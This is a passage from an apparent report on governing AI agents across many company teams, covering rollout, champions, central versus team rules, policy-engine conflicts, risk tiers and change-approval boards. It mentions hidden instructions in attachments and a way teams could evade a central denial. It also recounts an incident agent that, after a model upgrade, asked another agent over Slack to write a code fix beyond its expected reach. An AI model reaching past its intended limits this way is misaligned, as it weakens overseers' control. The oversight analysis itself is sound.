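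The agent then starts with a small share of customers. Vogels described the same practice at Amazon, which introduced new services slowly and measured how customers responded. If the support desk gets 2,000 tickets a week, a 2% trial gives the agent 40, few enough for a clerk to read in full. But an agent that mishandles 7% of tickets would still get through 40 without an error about one time in twenty. To rule out an error rate of 1% with the same confidence, the team needs about 300 tickets without an error, which would take nearly eight weeks at that pace.

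Finally, the team writes down what will trigger a new review, including a new model, a change to the instructions or a new tool. Anthropic advises running the automated tests on every change to the agent and every model upgrade. A reworded greeting may need only those tests and a quick look from a colleague. A new tool requires another full review, even if it seems harmless. One that reads attachments, for example, gives attackers another place to hide instructions. The support team should also rerun the tests when something changes outside the agent, such as the terms of the late-delivery credit. It is likely to hear of such changes before anyone in security does.

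If each agent takes a day to review, the 40 teams working in parallel could finish the first round in two weeks, while a single outside reviewer would need nearly two years. The total number of working days spent on review is the same either way.

### Champions inside the teams

Few teams will review their agents carefully without help. One way to help is to train a "champion", a team member who knows more than the others about a subject and spends part of the week on it. Software companies have long done this for security. *Collaborative Application Security Testing for DevSecOps*, a 2022 study of how developers and security teams work together, describes a security champion as a developer who pays special attention to security and helps bridge the gap between the two groups.

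The best-documented programme for the agent era began in August 2025 at Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App. Fifty developers from different teams spent 30% of their time preparing their teams' code for AI agents, the equivalent of 15 full-time people in an engineering organisation of 3,500. Angie Jones, who ran the programme, chose them after a week of talking to technical leads and managers. Jones (2026) recounts in *Building an AI Native Engineering Org* that pressure from the top had put many engineers off AI, and that they listened more readily to a teammate they had trusted for years.

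The champions wrote files of instructions for agents, covering how a codebase works, how to test it, and what an agent should and shouldn't do there. In large repositories, one of which had more than 650 services, they put shared guidance at the top level and let individual services add their own. What worked for web developers often didn't work for mobile developers, so each champion adapted the approach.

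Block said that within three months AI-authored code had risen by 69%, reported time savings by 37%, and the number of automated pull requests 21-fold. *Building an Autonomous Engineering Org* (2026), a write-up of another talk by Jones, notes that the talk gave no baselines, absolute volumes or methods of measurement, so the 21-fold rise could have started from very few pull requests. More importantly for governance, the figures cover output but leave out errors and security incidents. The rules in the champions' files are also only instructions, which an agent can still break.

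Block's experience also shows a limit of review by colleagues. Engineers began to produce three or four times as many pull requests, which piled up waiting for review. Block had one AI system look for problems and another fix them before a person looked, which reduced complaints about sloppy work, but Jones still said review was "not a solved problem". Even after broad training, a noticeable gap remained between the champions and other engineers. Block later laid off nearly half its staff, so it will be hard to separate the programme's longer-term effects from those of the layoffs.

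Figures on security champions cover many more firms but have a similar weakness. They come from BSIMM, a long-running study of companies' software security programmes. Synopsys, the software company that published the fourteenth edition, reported that firms with a champions programme scored on average 25% higher than firms without one. In the next edition, 92% of the top-scoring fifth of firms had champions, against fewer than 35% of the bottom fifth, according to the trade publication Information Security Buzz.

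Those gaps are large, but Black Duck's *Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM)* scores firms on how many security activities assessors observed, not on vulnerabilities or breaches. Higher-scoring firms also tend to have older security programmes. Champions may make software safer, or they may just be something that well-established programmes eventually add.

### Uneven standards and shared deadlines

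The most obvious weakness of per-team review is that 40 teams will apply 40 different standards. The support team may run 50 cases ten times each, while another team tries three questions by hand, and both will record their agents as "approved". This can happen without anyone being lazy, since, as Anthropic observes, two engineers can read the same specification and disagree about how an agent should handle unusual cases.

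Defenders of per-team review reply that some of this variation is right, because an agent that only searches the staff handbook doesn't need the support agent's tests. They can also point to Block, where teams free to choose their own methods converged on a similar set of components, and the company then scored repositories on each component. That is encouraging, but the people involved were 50 handpicked enthusiasts with time set aside for the work.

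An attacker can look for the team that skipped testing for prompt injection, so the weakest review matters more than the average one for preventing attacks. If each of 40 teams independently has a 95% chance of testing properly, the chance that all of them do is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. Uneven judgement about refunds does less damage, because a mistake by the support team mostly affects its own customers.

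A colleague who reviews the agent usually shares the author's deadline. If the support team has promised to launch on Monday, the reviewer has a reason to overlook thin testing. Having to run the agent afterwards gives the team a reason to be careful, but only about problems that will come back to it. Some harms affect other teams, or customers who never find out.

A company can also change the rewards, as Jensen and Meckling's argument would suggest. *Security Incentivization* (2026) tested small payments to development teams, tied to automated security measurements. Teams with the incentive had significantly fewer issues relative to the amount of code than the control group, and the difference wasn't just due to writing more code. The improvement was clearest in server-side code. But the study measured success by findings from automated scanners, so the result doesn't show that the code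 was harder to attack. The paper calls for larger studies in professional settings. A company applying this approach to agents would also have to decide what to measure, and a bonus for passing tests would tempt a team to write easy ones.

A more basic problem for small teams is that nobody on them may know much about security. Champions help, but they take staff time. If each of the 40 teams had a champion who spent 30% of their time on the role, as at Block, the work would equal that of 12 full-time people, and a team of four would give up 7.5% of its working time. Several small teams could share a champion, but that person would know each team's work less well, and local knowledge is the reason for reviewing inside the team.

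Finally, 40 teams may each write the same planted-ticket test. Anthropic tried several arrangements for its own tests and found that it worked best to have dedicated teams own the testing infrastructure while product teams and subject experts write most of the tasks and run them. Block's champions likewise contributed proven workflows to shared libraries. This way, one security specialist can write the planted-ticket test for everyone, and the support team can spend its time on cases like the shop with the old address.

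## The case for a central minimum with team-owned rules

Advocates of federated governance want to divide the rules for agents much as Anthropic divides the work on its tests. A central group would decide anything that must be the same everywhere or involves more than one team, and the teams would decide the rest. For the support agent, the central group would decide where confidential data may go, how the agent logs in and what the log records. The support team would set the rules for refunds, tone and when to pass a ticket to a clerk.

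AWS's *Managing AI agent sprawl across business units* calls this arrangement "self-service first". A central council sets the security minimum and keeps the registry, and each business unit builds and runs its own agents inside those limits.

GitLab, which makes tools for software developers, runs its internal AI work this way and explains why in its staff handbook. According to GitLab's *Hub & Spoke & Hub*, a central team working alone is too removed from the business and delivers solutions that don't meet its needs, often months after the request. But employees building on their own duplicate one another's work, and nobody ranks their competing urgent requests. GitLab considers duplication the largest risk of a federated model, so its builders must look for an existing tool before making a new one.

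### Deciding together and dividing the decisions

An older study of company IT appears to count against this position. Weill (2004), in *Don't Just Lead, Govern*, reported on research with Jeanne Ross that included a survey of chief information officers at 256 enterprises in 23 countries. One of Weill's six types of IT decision-making is "federal", in which the centre and the business units decide together. This type was associated with poorer results for four of the five kinds of decision studied, the exception being which business applications a company needs. Weill attributed the poorer results to slow decisions and to compromises that gave neither the centre nor the units what they needed.

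However, a company can follow the federated position without making many federal decisions in Weill's sense. A committee of security and support managers that debated every rule for the support agent would be making federal decisions. If security alone decides where confidential data may go and support alone decides about refunds, the two seldom need to meet. Weill's results give some support to dividing decisions this way. In one of the three best-scoring arrangements, IT leaders alone chose the technical architecture, while the centre and the units chose applications together.

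Firms in the survey also asked for input far more often than they shared decisions. On the principles for using IT, 83% took input from both the centre and the units, but only 14% let the two decide jointly. Security could likewise consult the support team about the ban on confidential data and then decide alone.

The study gives only modest support because the officers rated their own companies' governance, and the IT they managed dates from 2002. *A Matrixed Approach to Designing IT Governance*, an article from the same research, reports no single best formula.

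### When a central rule and a team rule disagree

Suppose a central rule forbids all agents from sending confidential data outside the company. The support team's courier needs customers' names and addresses to trace lost parcels, so the team writes a rule that lets its agent send confidential data to the courier. When the agent emails a customer's address to the courier, the central rule forbids the email and the team's rule allows it, so the policy engine needs a way to choose between them.

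One method is to let any denial override every permission. In Cedar, the AWS language for access rules, a single matching "forbid" blocks a request no matter how many rules permit it. A request that no rule permits is also blocked. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* applies the same method to agents' tool calls. Under this method, the email to the courier is not sent, and the support team's rule has no effect.

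The other method is to apply the more specific rule. The team's rule names one agent and one recipient, while the central rule covers all agents and all outsiders, so the email goes out.

| Central rule | Team rule | If any denial wins | If the more specific rule wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No confidential data to outsiders | Allowed for the courier | Blocked | Sent |
| Email to the courier allowed | Support agent may not email the courier | Blocked | Blocked |
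| New ban on all email to the courier, after a break-in there | Older permission for the support agent | Blocked | Sent |

The second row shows that a team can be stricter than the centre under either method, but the methods differ when a team wants to be more lenient. If the more specific rule wins, any of the 40 teams can override a central ban by writing a narrower permission, so the central minimum isn't binding. The last row is worse because the support team has done nothing wrong. Its permission was sensible when the team wrote it, but now cancels an emergency order.

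A drawback of letting any denial win is that when a central ban is too broad, no team can fix it locally, and all 40 have to wait for the centre to narrow it.

A company can use both methods if it separates the rules that must hold from those that are only starting points. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes this for Codex, its coding agent. Administrators set "requirements", which users can't override, and "managed defaults", which users can change, but only until the next launch. A central command rule can forbid a command or make Codex ask a person before running it, but it can't allow one. When central and local rules both match, the most restrictive decision applies. For example, if a central rule makes Codex ask before it publishes code, a local rule can't remove that requirement.

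The ban on sending confidential data would be a requirement for the support agent. A $50 refund limit for all new agents could be a default, which the support team then raises to $100.

Codex runs without the requirements a company keeps in OpenAI's cloud if it can't fetch them and has no valid saved copy. Companies can also install requirements on the computer itself, which seems wise for any rule they regard as a minimum. When a user belongs to two groups with different cloud requirements, Codex applies only the first matching set and doesn't use the second to supply rules the first leaves out.

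Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a draft specification for software that checks agents' actions, has similar gaps. Central rules sit in a top folder and teams' rules in the folders below. If a team writes a rule with the same name as a central denial and marks it as a replacement, the engine discards the team's version. But a team's file can switch off inheritance, which makes the engine ignore every rule above it. As the draft describes merging, a team could also get around the denial by giving its permission a new name and a higher priority number, because the rule with the highest priority wins by default. So besides guarding its own rules, the security team has to control who can edit the settings that decide whether those rules apply.

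### Exceptions with an owner and an end date

If any denial wins, the support team can reach the courier only through an exception inside the central rule. The rule could look like this in Rego, the language of the earlier examples:

```rego
package agents.minimum

forbidden if {
    input.data_label == "confidential"
    not input.recipient_domain in data.company_domains
    not excepted
}

excepted if {
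    some e in data.exceptions
    e.agent == input.agent
    e.recipient_domain == input.recipient_domain
    time.now_ns() < time.parse_rfc3339_ns(e.ends)
}
```

The first block forbids an email if its data is confidential, the recipient is outside the company and no exception applies. The second block goes through a list of exceptions, calling each one `e`, and looks for one that names this agent and this recipient and hasn't ended yet. The security team can add an exception to the list without touching the rule:

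```json
{
  "agent": "support-agent",
  "recipient_domain": "courier.example",
  "reason": "tracing lost parcels",
  "owner": "m.keller@example.com",
  "ends": "2027-01-31T00:00:00Z"
}
```

The last condition in the rule fails at the end of January, so the ban returns even if everyone has forgotten about the courier. Without an end date, the permission would stay open until someone remembered to remove it. Before the exception ends, security can ask its owner whether the agent still needs it. The exception only lifts the central ban, so if the engine denies whatever no rule allows, one of the team's own rules must also allow the action.

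This exception is also too broad, because it would let the agent send the courier a full account history when the courier needs only a name and an address. A better exception would list the permitted fields, provided the gateway can recognise them in an email.

Suppose each of the 40 teams gets one exception a month. If none ends, the company has 480 after a year, and nobody will know which ones still matter. If each lasts 90 days, about 120 are open at any time. That is still a lot, and somebody has to renew the ones teams still need. An approver who sees the same request for the fourth time will probably approve it without much review. An exception that expires in the busiest week of December would also stop the agent from tracing parcels when customers lose the most. Reminding the owner two weeks ahead would prevent most lapses like this.

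Exceptions can also help the centre improve its rules. Weill described how UPS, the delivery company, handled business units' requests to depart from its technical standards. The manager who wanted the exception and an IT architect each wrote a page on why it was necessary. If they couldn't agree, the question went to a committee, then to the chief information officer, and finally to the executive committee. UPS kept a list of the exceptions it had granted and reviewed it to decide which systems to rebuild to its standards. If 15 of the 40 teams ask for an exception for the same courier, the security team should change the rule.

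UPS's procedure covered new computer systems, which take months to build. A support team that needs an exception for a product recall can't wait for an executive committee, so it would need a faster route for short, narrow requests.

### AWS's test, tiers and division of work

AWS offers the most detailed version of the federated position. In its version, an agent needs central governance if it can modify data outside its own business unit, or if its failure could affect another unit or someone outside the company. Otherwise the unit can launch it without the council's approval, although the agent still needs a registry entry and a named owner.

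The support agent fails this test because its mistakes reach customers, while an agent that arranges the support team's shifts passes. The answer is less clear for an agent that only reads another unit's sales figures. AWS's comparison table treats any access to other units' data as a reason for central governance, but the test mentions only modifying it.

AWS then sorts agents into four risk tiers, which are classes that each get a set level of review:

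| Tier | Agents | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety-critical or customer-facing | Full central governance, formal certification, continuous monitoring, and a person involved in decisions |
| 2 | Working across business units or with shared data | Central standards, a review of access to other units' data, and no automatic trust between units' agents |
| 3 | Internal to one business unit | The unit governs within central limits, with a periodic central review |
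| 4 | Personal productivity | Self-service on an approved platform, with no write access to shared systems |

The support agent is in Tier 1, along with agents that run physical machinery. This is stricter than the phrase "self-service first" suggests. In a company that deals mostly with the public, a large share of the useful agents could have to go to the council. These would include an agent that tells customers when the shop opens, unless the company sets the tier boundary differently, which AWS allows.

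Within this scheme the council and the units divide eight functions:

| Function | Central council | Business unit |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | Runs it, makes registration compulsory, looks for duplicates | Registers its agents and searches before building |
| Identity and access | Sets standards, issues identities, holds a company-wide off switch | Requests identities and limits each agent's permissions |
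| Guardrails | Sets and enforces the security minimum | Adds rules for each agent and assesses each use |
| Monitoring | Provides the tools and looks for anomalies | Watches its own agents |
| Cost | Tracks the company's total spending | Justifies each agent's cost |
| Compliance | Sets the boundaries for data between units and audits them | Keeps records for the audit |
| Incidents | Steps in when the whole company is at risk | Responds first and passes on anything that crosses units |
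| Release | Provides templates, quality standards and tests | Runs its own releases |

This arrangement assigns most of the five jobs from the customer-support example. The council writes and enforces the minimum rules, the unit adds its own, the agent's tier determines who reviews it, and the council and the unit split the response to an incident. But none of the eight functions includes granting exceptions. Deciding who may depart from a central rule, and for how long, largely determines how much freedom a unit has.

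AWS treats central control as temporary for most companies, with possible exceptions for those under strict regulation. The council first approves agents, later only monitors them, and in the end only audits what the units do. To judge whether a unit is ready for more control, AWS suggests looking for five things:

- at least two quarters without a critical incident
- more than 90% of its agents in the registry
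- a dedicated governance lead
- consistent tracking of what each agent costs
- success in a company-wide governance review

The condition about incidents is weak because a careless unit could meet it by luck. If a unit averages one critical incident a year and incidents occur at random, it has about a 61% chance (e^−0.5) of going two quarters without one. A company also can't tell whether 90% of its agents are registered without knowing how many are unregistered.

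The framework is a vendor's advice, and AWS reports no measured outcomes: no company's incidents, delays or costs before and after adopting the scheme.

### Microsoft's practice with its own agents

Microsoft's IT department describes its practice in more detail. Much of its control starts with the tool an employee uses to build an agent. Employees in any role can use tools whose agents only look things up, while software engineers get tools whose agents can change data and run whole workflows. Someone using the simplest tool can't make an agent that issues refunds, whatever they write in its instructions, so nobody needs to check the instructions for that.

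| Building tool | What the agent can do | How far it can spread without central review |
|---|---|---|
| SharePoint's agent builder | Answer questions from documents on a SharePoint site | Anyone with the link or in a shared chat |
| Agent Builder in Microsoft 365 Copilot | Answer questions from documents, websites and preapproved sources | Anyone with the link |
| Copilot Studio | Read data, or also write it, through connections to other systems | Ten people |
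| Microsoft Foundry | Take actions through other systems' interfaces | Not to the company catalogue or as a Teams app |

The read-only agents need no review because their access depends on their creators' access and the company already has controls on its data. Those controls include four confidentiality labels, from "public" to "highly confidential". Each site's administrator sets its default label, and software scans for sensitive items with too little protection. If an owner shares a folder too widely, an agent built on that folder could still expose the contents. Microsoft acts afterwards, when somebody asks it to take the agent down.

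Before an agent with wider powers enters the company-wide catalogue, it must pass reviews for security, privacy, accessibility and responsible AI, plus one specific to the environment it was built in. Some agents need additional reviews. Microsoft's Employee Self-Service Agent, which handles questions about IT, human resources and buildings, can access sensitive personal information, so European works councils (bodies that represent employees) reviewed it too.

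In slides for a conference in April, Microsoft (2026) sorted agents into colour categories for publishing. The company approves a green agent automatically. A yellow one goes live while the review is still running, an amber one has to wait for approval, and a red one needs a high-risk exception. The assessment covers the kind of data, the agent's permissions, whether it can write as well as read, whether it acts outside the company's own systems, and how autonomous it is. Nobody has to wait for a yellow agent, but colleagues may spend some days using one that then fails its review.

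Microsoft expects agents built by professional developers to meet its policies within 14 days of registration. In its experience, agents tend to fall out of compliance when the policies, measures or deadlines change. Each improvement to the central minimum can therefore put previously compliant agents in breach, a drawback of central rules that AWS's framework leaves out.

When an employee leaves, Microsoft deletes the agents that belong only to that person. Team agents stay, but the team has to periodically confirm that someone is still accountable for them. In its April slides, Microsoft sets a general rule of two owners per agent, at least one of them a full-time employee, and tells administrators to delete agents that have no owner. According to the slides, it doesn't enforce ownership for the simplest agents because it considers the risk low if someone else takes them over. Deletion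 keeps abandoned agents from piling up, but it could also remove an agent that a dozen colleagues use every day, which is probably why Microsoft asks for a second owner when an employee shares an agent that has embedded files.

Microsoft sells most of the tools in this account, and it doesn't report how many incidents the system has prevented or how long its reviews take. It does admit in the slides to "partial blind spots" in monitoring and audit.

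### Who decides at GitLab, OpenAI and Anthropic

Under GitLab's *Prompts are Process*, any employee can build an agent for personal use, but the agent needs an owner and a review before it becomes the standard tool for a department or the company. A department's head owns an agent that serves only that department, and an "AI transformation owner" in the department maintains it. A code repository's maintainers own an agent that belongs to that repository, and a suitable central department owns an agent that everyone can use. Agents that involve sensitive data, regulated work or promises to customers need a heavier review.

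GitLab centralizes technical decisions more than AWS does. The department decides which problems to solve and in what order, but the central AI team decides how to solve them, chooses the tools, and reviews security and data. Under GitLab's *Operating Rhythm*, requests for new agents go through the department, while bugs and security problems go straight to the central team.

Software enforces only part of this. According to GitLab's *Governance posture*, the company can restrict an approved agent to one department in Glean, one of its platforms. In Claude, GitLab can't restrict a shared skill (a reusable set of instructions) this way, so the limit holds only if the skill's owner enforces it.

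Two AI laboratories have described how they handle their own agents. In May, OpenAI (2026) explained that its administrators set the requirements for Codex and that it tests different configurations for different teams on top of a common baseline. Users can approve some actions that cross the agent's limits. An automatic reviewer can also approve low-risk actions, and riskier ones if the user has given enough authority. When an alert flags possible unusual behavior by Codex, another AI system examines the logs and passes its analysis to the security team.

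According to *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026), security reviewers at Anthropic ask what untrusted content a proposed agent reads, what it can do and on whose behalf, how much damage it could cause, and whether anyone would see that damage. Administrators then release the agent to a small group and widen access gradually. Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of security, says that an employee who uses an agent with their own login is accountable for the result. Accountability gets unclear when an agent carries that login into systems the employee isn't watching. Employees outside engineering built the agents that Anthropic's compliance staff use, on a platform where the security team can see those agents.

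Administrators or security staff set the limits at both laboratories, and users or builders have some freedom within them. Neither account describes how the product teams and the security team settle disagreements about rules.

### Tiers that teams can game and tiers that go stale

Teams have a reason to stay below any tier that brings extra work, and a tier assigned from a form depends on teams describing their agents accurately. A team of 40 people with a Copilot Studio agent could make four copies and share each with ten colleagues instead of sending one through the catalogue reviews. The support team could describe its agent as one that "drafts replies for a clerk", which sounds harmless, and later set the system to send any draft that the clerk hasn't changed within a minute.

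A company can make this harder by basing an agent's tier on what it can actually do. The registry holds each agent's tools and permissions, and a gateway like Uber's handles its calls. If a Tier 3 agent gets a tool that sends email to customers, software can move the agent to Tier 1 and block the tool until someone reviews it. Microsoft's limits on building tools go further because the software enforces them, so nobody has to classify the agent correctly.

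The same check would catch most outdated tiers. AWS says an agent moves to a higher tier when it gains access to data across units, but somebody or something has to notice. If each of 400 agents gained one new tool every six months, the company would have about 15 such additions a week.

An agent's behavior can change even when its permissions don't. Anthropic had built an agent to help with security incidents. It could read production logs, use the company's Slack and draft a report. In November 2025, Anthropic moved it from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent worked out the cause and saw that the human responder hadn't arrived. It then used Slack to ask another agent, which had access to the code, to write a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went live, as Anthropic's rules required, and no harm resulted.

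The incident agent had the same formal access as the day before, but with its new model it could get code written through Slack. That route had been open all along, and the older model hadn't used it. Clinton concludes that a company should limit an agent's access and actions instead of relying on what it believes the current model can't do. For tiers, that means counting everything an agent could reach through the people and agents it can talk to, which will push many agents into a higher tier. Reviewing an agent again after each change of model is a precaution that takes less work, though a reviewer might not have predicted this behaviour either.

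### Autonomy as well as reach

AWS's four tiers depend mainly on how far an agent reaches. AWS adds in a note that the need for governance is really the possible damage multiplied by the agent's autonomy, so a highly autonomous agent inside one unit may need more oversight than a closely supervised one that crosses units. It gives no scale for damage or autonomy.

Suppose a company scores each agent from 1 to 5 for damage and for autonomy, then multiplies the two scores. An engineering team's agent deletes old test databases without asking anyone. It scores 2 for damage and 5 for autonomy, which gives 10. Another agent collects sales figures from every unit and drafts a monthly summary for a manager to check. It scores 4 for damage and 1 for autonomy, which gives 4. By the tiers alone, the first agent belongs in Tier 3 and the second in Tier 2, so the agent that deletes databases gets less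 central attention despite its higher score.

The note is right about the direction, but the multiplication shouldn't be taken literally. If the company had started its scales at 0 instead of 1, the two agents would score 4 and 0, and the sales agent would seem to need no governance. A simpler approach is to move an agent up one tier if it can do something irreversible without a person's approval. Microsoft's colour scheme already counts autonomy as a risk factor, though the slides don't include its weight.

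### Jobs that fall between the centre and the team

When two groups share a job, each may assume the other has done a necessary check. In AWS's scheme, the council issues an agent's identity and the unit limits its permissions. In the case of the forgotten tool for exporting the customer list, the council may assume that support asked only for what it needs, while support assumes that the council would have refused anything dangerous. Each has done its own part, and the agent can still export the list. Monitoring has the same weakness. The council looks for anomalies and the unit watches its own agents, but at night neither may be looking.

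BCG describes a large biopharma company with hundreds of agents where each software platform had its own controls. Under this federated governance, the company ended up with duplicated effort, inconsistent standards and no clear view of its costs. BCG says the lack of a central team with the authority to enforce common controls can be the biggest source of friction in setting them up.

BCG doesn't report results for this company. The case is also weaker evidence against a central minimum than the word "federated" suggests, because each platform governed itself and the company had no shared minimum. BCG's remedy, common identity and enforcement with freedom for teams to choose their platforms, is close to what AWS and GitLab recommend. But the company's experience shows how easily a federated model can end up without a central minimum if nobody is clearly responsible for it.

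Naming an owner helps, though the number of owners matters. With two owners, as at Microsoft, an agent still has an owner if one resigns, but each may leave the checking to the other. GitLab mostly names one owner for each kind of decision, including one for the security review, and publishes how quickly that reviewer should respond.

People also have to know about the division. The officers in Weill's survey estimated that only 38% of senior managers in their companies could accurately describe how the company governed its IT. That share was the best predictor of how well the officers rated the governance. About half of managers could describe it in the better-performing half of companies, compared with fewer than 30% in the poorer performers. The officers supplied both the share and the rating, so a confident officer may have inflated both. A company can still test the idea quickly on its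 own agents by asking the support team and the security team separately who would switch off the support agent on a Sunday. If each names the other, neither team has taken responsibility for it.

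## Does approval by outsiders catch mistakes, and what does the wait cost?

Under AWS's tiers, the support agent can't launch until a central council has approved it. The wait is worthwhile only if outsiders catch mistakes that the support team would miss. Companies have decades of experience with change advisory boards, a similar arrangement for ordinary software.

A change advisory board decides whether a proposed change may go live, and most of its members come from outside the team proposing it. The team usually submits a form describing the change, its risks and how to undo it, and the board reviews the pending forms at a regular meeting. According to DORA, the Google research programme that recommends peer review, companies want this process to make changes less risky and to give regulators evidence that somebody authorised each one.

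### What DORA's survey found

Much of the case against boards comes from DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019), a survey of almost 1,000 people who work with software. DORA asked how often their organisation released software, how long a finished change took to reach users, what share of changes caused a failure, and how long it took to restore service afterwards. It then sorted respondents into four groups, from "elite" to "low". The low group released between once a month and once every six months, and about half of its changes caused a failure.

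Respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be in the low-performing group if their organisation required an outside board or a senior manager to approve significant changes. DORA found no evidence that this kind of approval was associated with fewer failed changes. Its data did support the hypothesis that extra approvals slow a team down, so it releases bigger batches less often, and the bigger batches fail more. People who understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times more likely to be in the elite-performing group.

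The figure of 2.6 can make the risk look larger than it is, because only 12% of respondents were in the low group. If half of all respondents had outside approval, and 2.6 is treated as a simple ratio of shares, about 17% of those with outside approval would have been low performers, compared with 7% of those without it. About five out of six organisations with a board or similar body would still have avoided the low group.

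DORA recruited respondents through mailing lists, social media and its sponsors' contacts, and asked them to pass the survey on, so it probably missed most organisations unfamiliar with the fast, automated delivery it studies. Respondents rated their own organisations, and only once, so the survey can't show whether approvals or poor performance came first. DORA remarks that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals. If so, poor performance leads to approvals at least some of the time. The link between approvals and performance was also among the statistically weaker ones in DORA's model. It was significant at the 5% level, while most of the others were significant at the 0.1% level.

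I think the finding on failed changes has a bigger problem.

 

DORA recorded failure rates in six bands, and the lowest was 0 to 15%. A board that cut failures from 10% of changes to 5% would have left its company in the same band, so the survey could easily have missed a worthwhile benefit.

### A million changes at British financial firms

*Implementing Technology Change* (2021), a report by Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), draws on records as well as opinions. It covers more than a million changes that a sample of firms made to their live systems in 2019. Only 1.6% of them caused an incident, according to *New FCA report highlights technology change risk to consumers*, an article from Out-Law, a law firm's news service. The rate was 3.8% for major changes, meaning those with a high risk or impact. The FCA and DORA may have defined failure somewhat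 differently, but both rates are well within DORA's best band.

The boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and in some firms they rejected none, according to HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021). The FCA suggested that boards may do more to coordinate changes than to check their quality, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021). DORA would keep boards for roughly that purpose, to tell teams about each other's changes and settle trade-offs between a launch date and a risk. Osborne Clarke's *FCA publishes analysis of risks and impact of new technology* (2021) describes a tendency towards "rubber-stamping" and suggests that firms which expressed confidence in their own boards may have overrated them.

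The boards may have had too much to read. King, in *Major tech changes more likely to cause incidents*, gives an average of 35,000 changes per firm, which implies a sample of fewer than 30 firms. Major changes led to 2,600 incidents, at a rate of 3.8%, which implies about 68,000 major changes, or roughly 46 per firm per week. If a firm sent them all to one board that met for two hours a week, the board would have less than three minutes for each.

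Still, a high approval rate doesn't prove that a board is careless. Take two invented boards that each receive 1,000 major changes, 60 of them faulty:

| | Careful board | Careless board |
|---|---|---|
| Changes rejected | 80 | 80 |
| Approval rate | 92% | 92% |
| Faulty changes stopped | 30 | 5 |
| Faulty changes among the approved | 30 of 920 (3.3%) | 55 of 920 (6.0%) |

Suppose two boards approve the same share of proposals, but one reviews them carefully and the other picks its rejections at random. Nobody could tell which was which from their approval rates, and comparing their incident rates would work only if both received equally good proposals. A board can also improve a change without rejecting it, by asking for another test or a better way to undo it. Teams may drop their worst ideas because they know that a board will look. A board that rejected nothing all year might therefore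 have done some good that its approval record doesn't show.

Firms send major changes to boards because those changes are risky, so their higher incident rate isn't evidence against boards either. The 1.5% incident rate for emergency changes is also weak evidence against the usual checks, which these changes often skip. The FCA thought that staff might be more alert in an emergency, or that an incident was often already open when they made the change.

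One of the FCA's findings is more favourable to formal governance. Firms whose arrangements for governing changes had been in place for more than a year had a lower proportion of incidents than firms with newer ones. This supports keeping a procedure long enough for people to learn it, which fits DORA's result about clarity. It doesn't favour a board over peer review, since either can be long established. With fewer than 30 firms, it is also hard to separate the effect of the rules' age from other differences between settled and unsettled firms. Firms that made small, frequent releases also had fewer failures, and they tended to have newer technology. *Implementing Technology Change* (Moyle, Traill and Tyndall, 2021) points out that several of these success factors are linked.

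### How long a request waits

Queueing theory gives a rough idea of what outside approval costs in time. Suppose the central group can complete 50 reviews a week, requests arrive at random, and some reviews take longer than others. The simplest model treats the group as a single reviewer who handles one request at a time. The average time from request to decision, in weeks, is then

T = 1 / (50 − arrivals per week)

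| Arrivals per week | Share of capacity in use | Average time to a decision | Average number of open requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80% | 0.1 week (half a working day) | 4 |
| 48 | 96% | 0.5 week | 24 |
| 49.5 | 99% | 2 weeks | 99 |

From the first row to the last, arrivals rise by less than a quarter, but the time to a decision rises twentyfold. Reviewers can't save idle time from a quiet week for a busy one. When ordinary requests take up nearly all of the group's capacity, almost none is left to clear a backlog, so keeping reviewers busy all the time means long waits. At 50 arrivals or more, the queue keeps growing.

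Agents can also create bursts of review requests, which this model leaves out. If a provider retires a language model that all 400 agents use, they all need a new review at once. With 40 ordinary requests a week, the group has ten reviews a week to spare, so the 400 extra reviews take 40 weeks. By then the replacement may also be due for retirement. A company could avoid most of this backlog by rerunning each agent's tests automatically and sending reviewers only the agents whose results changed, plus the most dangerous ones.

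Suppose ten reviewers have separate queues, and each receives 4 requests a week and can handle 5. The same formula gives 1/(5 − 4), or one week. If the ten share a queue, they receive 40 requests a week and can handle 50, so the formula gives 1/(50 − 40), or 0.1 week, and the same people seem to be ten times as fast.

Part of that gain comes from the simplified model, which treats ten reviewers as one person working at ten times the speed. Each review still takes one person a fifth of a week on average, so the standard formula for ten reviewers with a shared queue gives a total of about 0.24 week. Sharing still cuts the wait before a review starts from 0.8 week to about 0.04, because no reviewer sits idle while a colleague has requests waiting.

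This favours a central group, provided its reviewers are as quick and as well informed as the people they replace. If unfamiliar agents slowed each central reviewer from 5 reviews a week to about 4.1, the advantage would disappear. A reviewer who first has to learn what the month-end credit is could easily lose that much time. The comparison also assumes that local reviewers let requests pile up, though they can often look at a small change the same afternoon.

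The harm from waiting depends on what is delayed. Launching a new agent two weeks late postpones its benefits, but delaying a fix to an agent that leaks data allows two more weeks of leaks. For this reason, DORA recommends making the normal process fast enough to use in emergencies. Waiting also encourages the large batches in DORA's hypothesis. If the support team expects a two-week wait, it may save up five changes to the agent's instructions and submit them together. If the agent then starts refusing legitimate refunds, the team has to investigate all five changes as possible causes.

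### Independence, and how much of it a colleague has

The main argument for approval by outsiders is that they are independent. The simplest form of independent approval is segregation of duties, the rule that someone other than the author of a change must approve it. Several regulatory frameworks require this, including the payment-card industry's security standard. Under this rule, a dishonest employee needs an accomplice to divert refunds.

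The "three lines" model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors promotes, takes the separation further. The people who run a business activity manage its risks, specialists in risk and compliance support and challenge them, and internal auditors check both groups. At the company with 400 agents, the support team would be in the first line, and the security team would do much of the second line's work. An auditor would later check whether the reviews had been good.

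US bank regulators want statistical models to face "effective challenge" from people with the right expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get something changed. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the regulators' 2011 guidance on checking these models, SR 11-7, on 17 April.

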